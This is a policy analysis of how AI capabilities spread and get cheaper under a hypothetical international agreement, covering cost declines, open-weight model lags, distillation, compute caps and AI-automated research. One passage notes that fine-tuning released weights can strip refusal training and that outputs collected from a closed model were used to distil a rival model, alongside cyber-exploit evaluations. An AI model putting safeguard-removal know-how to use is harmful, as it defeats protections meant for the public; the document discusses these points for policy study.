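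| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, hardware removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32.2) | too few models | too few models |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the first column as a fall of 5× to 10× a year and the last column as a fall of about 3× a year. The data on software are so sparse that the interval includes an increase in price.

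In the last step, Gundlach and colleagues divide by 1.43, which is correct if hardware costs fall by 30% a year. But the Epoch AI estimate they cite is that performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year, which calls for dividing by 1.3. The contribution of algorithms would then be about 3.5× or 3.6×. This change is well within the intervals, but the 3× figure is what remains after dividing out the hardware trend, so any error in that trend affects it.

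"Algorithms" here broadly includes better training data, distillation and designs that use only some of a model's parameters for each token. Many of these also save compute in training, so the 3× figure for use and the rates for training partly reflect the same progress.

The choice of which models to include affects the estimate more than the hardware correction does. When Gundlach and colleagues included all open-weight models, even those that were clearly worse value than an earlier one, the cost of a fixed GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, with an interval that includes no fall. A typical new open model was hardly cheaper for the same score. The higher rate applies to a government choosing one model to run, because it can take the cheapest.

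A government that runs its own copy pays for chips and electricity but not for a seller's profit, so the second column is the best guide to its costs. In that column, costs fall 4× to 5× a year if the government can buy new chips. If an agreement prevents it from buying them, its costs fall only as algorithms improve.

### Faster and slower estimates

The best-known recent estimate is higher. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the price of a fixed level of AI performance was falling 13× a year. Luke Emberson and David Roodman, who wrote the underlying study, tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five tests of mathematics, science and puzzle games. Like Gundlach and colleagues, they counted the tokens each model used, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese news report.

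In Emberson and Roodman's leading example, an OpenAI reasoning model of early 2025 could reach a given score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. They put the fall at 725-fold, or about 80-fold a year.

The cost in that example fell much faster than their average, which fits a pattern in their results. The cost of reaching a given level falls by about 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches it, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a full year, those rates would amount to 75× and 4.7× reductions. Gundlach and colleagues found something similar on GPQA Diamond, where prices fell 31× a year among the highest scores and 1.7× among the lowest.

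For a renouncing state, this would mean that the cost of using a newly forbidden capability falls fastest just after the state signs. But part of the early fall may come from shrinking profits. The first company to offer a capability can charge extra until competitors arrive, and Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that the cost of producing the capability need not fall as fast as its price. A state that runs its own model gains nothing when a seller drops that extra charge. Pplware notes that Emberson and Roodman did not test how much of the fall comes from sellers dropping it.

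The estimate also relies on tests that developers may train their models for, and it assumes that buyers always switch to the cheapest model. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* adds that the data begin only in 2023 and the earlier part of the curve is an extrapolation.

A price index of the kind that statistical agencies use shows a far slower fall. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built such an index from 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale based on 4,605 test scores. It estimates the monthly change in the price of a token at constant capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the index fell by about 40% (a factor of 1.7) a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

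Sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on the market, and existing models became only about 7% cheaper a year. Capability got cheaper mainly because new models launched at prices close to those of the weaker models they surpassed. Half of the decline in the price of capability happened in two months, February and September 2025.

Unlike Emberson and Roodman, Zhu averages over the models on sale, most of which are not the cheapest at their level of capability. This difference explains little of the gap between 1.7× and 13×, because when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level, the price per token still fell 1.6× a year for a middling level and 2.3× for a higher one. The studies also cover different periods, and models had reached both of Zhu's levels by January 2025, so the fastest price falls at those levels may already have happened. Zhu's samples were small at the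 start, with 14 models above the middling level and seven above the higher one.

Zhu's result depends on the capability scale too. Six of the ten tests that link older and newer models showed patterns consistent with questions leaking into training data. Removing those six lowered the estimated rate of decline because it changed the distances between models on the scale, though their ranking stayed almost the same. Across the methods Zhu compared, the annual decline ranged from 29% to 59%.

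The index rose by about 5% in the first seven months of 2026, with an interval from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. A shortage of computing power could be one reason, but Zhu does not test this, and seven months is too short a period to show whether the decline has paused or ended.

### Why a cheaper token need not mean a cheaper answer

Estimates of how fast the cost falls can be much higher when they are based on the price per token rather than the cost of a completed task. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford University's AI Index, in which the price of a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, or about 19× a year. Zhu cites a study by Epoch AI in which the price fell by between 9× and 900× a year, depending on the level of performance.

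The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model uses, and reasoning models use more. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, used about seven times as many tokens as the older Qwen2.5-72B, so the tests would cost the same only if its price per token were about a seventh of the older model's. Gundlach and colleagues give these longer answers as one reason their rates of decline are lower than those based on price per token. Their data also cover many more models and start later, so the difference between the rates does not measure the effect of longer answers alone.

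Nobody has yet separated that effect well. Zhu published a result for completed tasks, then withdrew it because the data could not show whether the price per task had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in July or August 2026, and Zhu had applied them to every earlier month.

A state can probably afford longer answers from a small reasoning model if it needs them for a limited number of valuable tasks. If it wants millions of people to use the model every day, the longer answers can cost more than the state saved with the smaller training run.

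### Why the frontier keeps getting more expensive

These falling costs don't apply to the newest capabilities. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their tests rose 3× to 18× a year. They explain that if the price of computing an answer falls tenfold, but a slightly better answer takes a hundred times as much computing, the better answer costs ten times as much as the old one did.

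Developers accept such costs because a reasoning model often becomes more accurate when it runs for longer on a problem, as *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run the strongest version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Frontier training costs have risen too, about 3.5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research that Hindustan Times cites.

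These rising costs matter to a renouncing state only if outsiders keep advancing the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues found that when they held the cost of the test constant, GPQA Diamond scores rose about half as fast among good-value models. Holding cost constant slowed progress much less in mathematics and software. A state with a small, fixed budget would therefore probably fall behind faster on science questions than in mathematics.

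## How much compute and skill do released models save?

The estimates so far assume that a state trains its own model. If it can download a released model that is good enough, its training cost for that level of capability falls to zero.

How much compute a released model saves a state depends on how much the state would have used to train its own. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About 31,000 A100 chips running at their rated speed would take a week to do that much computation. A wasteful developer could need far more to reach a similar capability. Epoch AI's much less certain estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which scores slightly lower than Kimi K2.5 on an index of general capability, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

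Kimi K2.5 also took nearly six times the compute that the draft by Scher and colleagues would allow. If the compute requirement falls 10× a year, a state that kept to the limit would have to wait about nine months to train an equally good model, even if it matched the most efficient developers, but it could download Kimi K2.5 immediately.

Testers in the US government have done what such a state would do. For *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the Chinese open-weight model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran it on CAISI's own cloud servers without using the service of its developer, Z.ai. They reproduced the scores that Z.ai had published for two tests, which suggests that their copy worked as well as the original.

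The largest models need more hardware. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Moonshot's July 2026 model, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the weights takes 20 of them. A cluster of that size could serve a small team. A state would need many more chips to offer the model to its whole population, but a covert project might not need to serve that many people.

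A release is also permanent. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them or withdraw the model. It loses these options for good once it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government. A state that kept a copy would still have the capability even if it later signed an agreement.

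### How far open models trail the frontier

Downloading alone gives a state at most the capability of the best released model. Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight model lagged behind the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it looked for the latest date on which the frontier model had not been clearly better than that day's best open-weight model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Because the scores are uncertain, researchers recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the results. They counted an open model as level with an earlier frontier model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. By this rule, open models lagged the frontier by an average of four months. The average difference in score was 8 points (90% interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

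The 5% rule favors open models. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the lag grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score by 18 November 2025, five months earlier.

For cyberattacks, AISI found a lag of four to seven months. It gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best models from February. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

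AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance and thinks its tests slightly understate their capabilities. But it warns that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

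As of July, Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models at cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. The most capable American models gained full control of the target program in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 got through 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

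The same model looked much closer to the frontier in everyday use. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general comparison of text models by the evaluator Arena. A single figure for the lag can therefore mislead a negotiator who cares about one dangerous skill.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest general figures, from December 2026. Raschka took each major open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and looked for the first publicly available closed model to reach it. A model's lag is smallest on the day its weights are released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had appeared in the meantime.

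Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Two other estimates put open models further behind. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes an October 2026 cyber result in which the best open model trails by six to seven months.

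| Measurement | Open-weight model | Capability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best available each day | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, April 2026, in Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
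| Raschka, November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | About 2 months at release |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | About 6 months at release |

Public tests probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can train for them. On the public science test GPQA Diamond, CAISI measured nearly equal scores for GLM-5.2 (91.4%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (90.9%). On a private test that developers haven't seen, in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

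*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests more broadly and finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Private tests can overstate the gap, though, because people who run them on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and those companies may run the models badly.

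For an agreement, four to eight months is a safer working range than the two months in Raschka's best case. All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

### Models on a consumer graphics card

Smaller open models run on hardware that no inspector could count. In August 2025, an Epoch AI study (copied on the Longterm Wiki) reported that the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card performed as well as frontier models had 6 to 12 months earlier. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500 and could run models of up to about 40 billion parameters.

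A model of that size fits on the card because users can store each parameter in four bits. Forty billion parameters then take up 20 of the card's 32 gigabytes.

The comparison covered two exam-style benchmarks, the Artificial Analysis index, and LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer. The measurement is also more than a year old. Kimi K3 has 70 times as many parameters as the largest models in the study, too many to fit on any gaming card.

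Barnett expects compute controls to stop working when someone can train a dangerous model on a single consumer chip. Running a released model on such a chip is much easier and already possible, though only for models well behind the frontier. A state could not credibly promise that nobody on its territory is doing this. But a single chip serves only one user or a few, so a government that wants thousands of copies working at once still needs a data centre.

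### What fine-tuning and distillation add

The state can also fine-tune a downloaded model, which means training it further on a relatively small set of examples to make it better at a particular job. Fine-tuning usually takes at most 1% of the compute used in the original training. For Kimi K2.5, that limit is 5.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which about 300 A100 chips could perform in a week at their rated speed.

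Fine-tuning can also undo the developer's restrictions. Many developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and AISI says that people with access to the weights can often reverse that training easily. Any limits that Moonshot or Z.ai builds into a model therefore offer little protection against a government that wants to use it for attacks.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distilling DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, takes around 4 billion tokens of data. Training the student, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, on that data once takes about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Four A100 chips running at their rated speed could do this in a week. If Alibaba trained the student on 18 trillion tokens, as it did the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the original training took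 about 4,500 times as much compute as the distillation.

The results depend heavily on the size of the student:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
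| Student, 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Anson Ho, who wrote the analysis for Epoch AI, thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed for a broad set of capabilities several-fold, though he calls the evidence patchy. One of his examples is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Ho treats the factor of six as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. He doubts that distillation can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

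Ho is writing about companies that train their own models from scratch and use a rival's outputs to improve them. A state that downloads both the teacher and the student pays only for the small last step of training. It gets a cheaper version of a capability that was already public. To go beyond the teacher, it would probably need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on many tasks. Ho expects developers to need this even to match the teacher's reasoning across many kinds of task.

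A state can also distil a closed model if the developer sells access. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as the R1 distillation used. Google has made a similar complaint about Gemini, and Fast Company Middle East reports that one actor allegedly sent the model more than 100,000 prompts.

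In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training could explain why the model is weak at cyberattacks. Anthropic's filters block advanced cyberattack requests, so outputs collected from its service would contain few examples to learn from.

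The explanation fits, but the evidence is circumstantial. Moonshot may have put less work into training for cyberattacks. Not every Chinese open model has this weakness either, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 about six months behind in general capability but only four months behind on cyber.

If The Decoder is right, closed developers have some control over what others can distil. They can filter dangerous answers or, as Ho suggests, sell their strongest models only to selected customers. A developer that releases its weights loses that control, because a state can then generate as much training data as it likes on its own machines.

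### How much skill a state still needs

A state that only wants to run a released model doesn't need most of the specialists it would take to build one. CAISI's staff, for example, ran GLM-5.2 with the settings that Z.ai recommended. They specialize in testing AI, but they didn't have to know how to design or train such a model.

To build a capability that nobody has released, the state needs its own researchers and engineers. Published work makes their job easier. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, even though little information was public. After OpenAI presented o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI gives both examples and suggests that one reason for the speed is that others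 are willing to put serious effort into copying something once a laboratory has shown that it works.

Yet copying still takes a lot of experimentation. MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. Although they can read published papers and study other companies' open models, they still have to find out which methods work on their own systems. A state that budgeted only for the final run would underestimate the compute and people it needs.

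According to Epoch AI, junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Researchers who change jobs take their knowledge with them, which can help a state that attracts them and hurt one that can't keep its own.

AI coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, can now do some of this work. Anthropic tests how much its models can speed up the code that trains a small AI model, and it reports that the speed-up rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. The gain depends on how slow the code was to begin with, so a large training run that skilled engineers have already optimised is unlikely to speed up by anything close to 52×. But the result suggests that an agent can replace much routine engineering when the goal is clear and a computer can check the work immediately.

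The savings are less clear for research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail, but they do show that an agent can carry out experiments without having the judgement to turn them into good research.

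A state catching up needs less of that judgement than a laboratory at the frontier, because it can choose methods that others have shown to work. It needs more judgement when it moves to a large training run. Someone has to decide whether a method that worked on a small model will work on a much bigger one, notice when the training is going wrong and choose whether to stop. A mistake at that scale can waste weeks of computing on thousands of chips, and an agent's success with small models is weak evidence of how well it would handle such decisions.

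The state may not need access to a foreign company's coding agents, since some capable ones are open-weight. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's models a commercial success (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). According to the newsletter Interconnects, open models are likely to stay close to the frontier in coding, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on users who had not yet received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

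CAISI's private test supports a more cautious estimate. The released GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% at rewriting programs, while the closed GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. So a state that relies on released agents gets weaker help than an OpenAI customer, but no supplier can cut off its access.

### What if releases stopped?

A strict agreement might end the supply of new open-weight models. Developers could no longer train anything above the limit, and governments could forbid them to publish what they had already trained. This is a serious objection to any forecast that open-weight models will keep improving.

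The companies that matter are also in only a few countries. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese, Amazon is American, and Mistral is French. Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Finke's hypothetical agreement between China and the members of NATO would cover all of these companies. If one capable developer stayed outside the agreement and kept releasing models, the best released model would keep improving.

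Governments would have to agree on this explicitly, because existing rules don't ensure it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models so far doesn't cover open ones. Companies also change their minds about releasing weights. Epoch AI reports that Meta moved away from open models after 2024, while Baidu gave up its commitment to closed ones, citing DeepSeek's example.

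Suppose all releases had stopped on 3 December 2026. Any state could still have a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the index that Raschka used, while the best closed model scored 368. The agreement could keep states from closing that gap, but it could not bring them below 337, a minimum that new releases would no longer raise.

The floor set by released models limits how far an agreement can roll AI back. If open models trail the frontier by six months when states sign, a limit set at the frontier level from three months earlier is above the best released model, but one set at the level from a year earlier is below it. In the second case, any state could already have a model that exceeds the limit, and could hardly prove that it had deleted the model.

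A state could get more from the same released weights over time. It could fine-tune the model for new jobs, let it work longer on hard problems or use it to train smaller models that are cheaper to run. If the agreement let the state buy new chips, each answer would also cost less. A state that wanted to pass the floor could start from the released weights instead of training from scratch, although it is unclear how much compute that would save.

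An agreement can still restrict how states use the largest released models. Running one copy of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter takes at least 20 data-centre chips, and running thousands of copies would take a facility that inspectors have a reasonable chance of finding. Inspectors would have almost no chance of finding a model on a gaming card, so an agreement could hardly stop a state from secretly using the best model that fits on one, at least on a small scale. In 2025, that model was 6 to 12 months behind the frontier on benchmarks.

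## Would costs keep falling if frontier development stopped?

The evidence suggests that if frontier development stopped, costs would keep falling, but more slowly, perhaps much more slowly. The measured rates all come from years when developers were racing each other and using more compute every year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew about 4.1× a year. A halt would end that growth, along with some of the experiments, large models and commercial pressure that produced cheaper methods. If costs stopped falling altogether, the renounced capability would stay expensive and the promise would keep its value.

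### Savings that grow with the size of the run

A *scale-dependent improvement* is a change in method that saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs. For example, it might save half the compute in a small run and 99% in a very large one. A change that saves half the compute at every size is scale-independent.

A group at MIT led by Hans Gundlach tried to work out which kind produced the progress of 2012–2023. They trained small language models with current methods, reversed one innovation at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most innovations made less than a twofold difference. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but all the changes together gave only 7.9-fold.

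The researchers then trained two designs at many sizes. The older one, the LSTM, reads text one word at a time and was the standard for language before 2017. The newer one, the Transformer, processes a whole passage at once and underlies today's language models. They fitted the same curve to each:

L = E + K × C^(−α)

As before, L is the loss and E is the error that no model can remove. C is the training compute and K is a constant. The exponent α, which describes how quickly the loss falls as compute grows, was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer.

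That small difference has a large effect on the compute required. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. On the fitted curves, this ratio grows in proportion to C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute, so it nearly doubles each time that compute rises tenfold. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so the gain from the later refinements hardly depended on scale.

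The other scale-dependent improvement is a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. A rule published in 2020 called for putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the model and the data should grow together. The two rules give similar results in smaller training runs but different results in large ones.

At the compute budgets of 2023, the researchers attribute a gain of 352× to the Transformer, 3.7× to the better balance and 2.6× to everything else they counted. The total is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. The first two gains, which depend on scale, multiply to 1,309×, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as little as 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law would give in ten years.

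These totals depend on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a run of that size takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used in the 2023 estimate. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total gain could range from 485× to 35,860×. The researchers acknowledge that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. They ran no experiments on training data and left out reasoning models. The finding that most of the gain depends on scale is more certain than the size of the total gain.

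### Which runs become cheaper?

For small training runs, the result implies slower progress than the usual rates suggest. That may not hold for a state trying to rebuild something large, because the saving depends on how much compute the capability took with the old method.

Suppose a state had promised not to build a capability that took an LSTM 10^24 FLOP to reach. If the fitted curves held that far, a Transformer would reach it with roughly a thousandth of the compute. If the state had kept that much compute, it could have rebuilt the capability as soon as it learned of the Transformer. A state that signs today can't get that saving again, because frontier models already use Transformers. It would need new ideas, but any scale-dependent idea would save the most compute on the large training runs it gave up.

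Scale dependence also distorts some measurements more than others. If researchers compare ever larger models and attribute the unexplained gains to the passage of time, they may count the growing benefit of an old idea as new progress. This could have inflated the 2.7× a year that Ho and colleagues found. Estimates that hold the score fixed and track the cheapest model that reaches it, such as the catch-up rates of 6× to 16× a year, are less prone to this error because a given idea can lower the cost of reaching that score only once. An agreement could still slow catch-up by taking away the large models that now help to train small ones and the experiments that produce new methods.

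Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) applies the result to policy. It predates the current edition of the MIT paper, so its figures differ from those above. It estimates an efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025 of 21,400× (about 3.5× a year) with compute growing as it did, but only 155× (about 1.9× a year) with compute held at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the smaller gain comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer.

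Forethought concludes that a cap on training runs would hold better than earlier work implied, which weakens the case for also banning research. But its estimate is for runs of 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and Forethought notes that the rate would differ at another size. Methods that have little effect at 10^18 FLOP may have a large one at the draft's limit of 10^24.

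The MIT group may also have understated how much efficiency gains depend on scale. They counted a 2× gain from designs that use only some of a model's parameters for each token, but Forethought cites one study that found a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20× at 10^20. Reinforcement learning, which produced the reasoning models, seems to work poorly on small models. Forethought thinks the gains from it probably depend on scale but knows of no conclusive evidence.

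### Could researchers still find new methods?

A cap on compute restricts research as well as training, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, asked how many innovations could have been developed under such a cap. He listed 36 pre-training innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated from the original paper how many operations the experiments took and how much hardware the researchers used.

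About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half with no more than eight H100 chips. Nine used almost no training compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and needed only a brief test, though some tests required many chips. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

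Researchers can find an innovation in small experiments even if most of its benefit appears only in large runs. The Transformer is the clearest example. The training runs in the original paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have allowed 25,000 times as much compute.

The MIT group warns that an improvement may look modest at small scale, or even make a small model worse, so researchers under a cap might discard it. The Transformer was already far more efficient than the LSTM at the scale used in 2017, but the next important design may not show such a clear advantage in small models.

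Barnett's count has other gaps:

- It includes only the experiments that researchers reported, so failed attempts and later tests at larger scale are missing.
- It leaves out the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of post-training.
- It gives each innovation equal weight, although the MIT results suggest that a few changes produced most of the gains. Losing half the list could cost very little or almost everything, depending on which half.

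The first two gaps probably make caps look weaker than they are. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully and might concentrate on methods suited to small runs. A cap on each run also lets them do many small ones, unless the agreement limits the total.

Caps may restrict research more in future. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the number of operations used in experiments grew about 2.5× a year. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100 chips. These figures are based on what researchers used when compute was plentiful, so they overstate what the same discoveries would need under an agreement.

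### What happens when compute for experiments stops growing?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume a much closer link between compute and progress. They study the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months.

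Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

Y is the time horizon and C is training compute. A measures the quality of the methods, so doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. The second equation describes how quickly A grows. X is the compute used for experiments, λ describes how much it helps to run more experiments, and β describes how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as methods improve.

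If compute and time horizons have both grown at constant rates, the model implies that the two rates are proportional, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues checked this against two families of AI models whose members share methods but differ in size. The relationship between compute and time horizon was close to their model's prediction, though two families are weak evidence.

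They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033, not in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. More recent METR data, which Tadepalli uses, show the horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023, so both of the 50% dates may be too late. The forecasts also assume the frontier keeps advancing with more compute, so they describe a slowdown rather than a halt.

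For a fixed capability, the second equation matters more, because the compute needed falls in proportion as A rises. If X stays constant, A still grows but at an ever lower rate:

A(t)/A(0) = (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

Here g is the growth rate of A when X stops growing. At the central catch-up rate of 10× a year, g is ln(10), or about 2.3. If β is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, the compute needed would fall about 20-fold in the first three years instead of 1,000-fold. A state that had kept a thousandth of the required compute would wait about 27 years for that to be enough, instead of three.

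This is the best reason to think that a halt could protect its own limits. But the result depends on β, which nobody knows well, and on the assumptions that only compute for experiments drives research and that all progress is new discovery. Developers differ so much in how efficiently they use compute that a state could gain a lot by learning methods others already have, without running any new experiments at the frontier. And if the agreement frees chips from large training runs, the state could use them for experiments, so X might jump after the halt begins.

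### What if AI systems did the research?

Human researchers might also stop being the limit on progress. If AI systems can do research, better methods let the same chips do more of it, which leads to still better methods. Tadepalli models this loop with the numbers of chips and human researchers held fixed.

His answer depends on two kinds of improvement. *Efficiency* is how much research a given amount of compute can do on tasks that AI can already perform. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. Capability gains alone don't increase the supply of AI researchers, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

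For efficiency, the test is a ratio:

return on research = growth in efficiency / growth in research effort

If the ratio is above one, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, which is enough to sustain the next doubling. Tadepalli estimates the ratio at 1.07 (0.92/0.86), with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The corresponding ratio for capability is 3.45, so efficiency is more likely than capability to be the obstacle.

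Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges in the published evidence. In 49% of them, both ratios were above one and progress accelerated on its own. He stresses that 49% is not the probability that this will happen. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

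The figure is even less informative about a world under an agreement. Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute for experiments (which Whitfill and colleagues treat as the only input) or for training new models. An agreement would restrict compute for both experiments and training. In the model, better efficiency alone could not sustain the acceleration if the agreement kept AI from taking over more research tasks.

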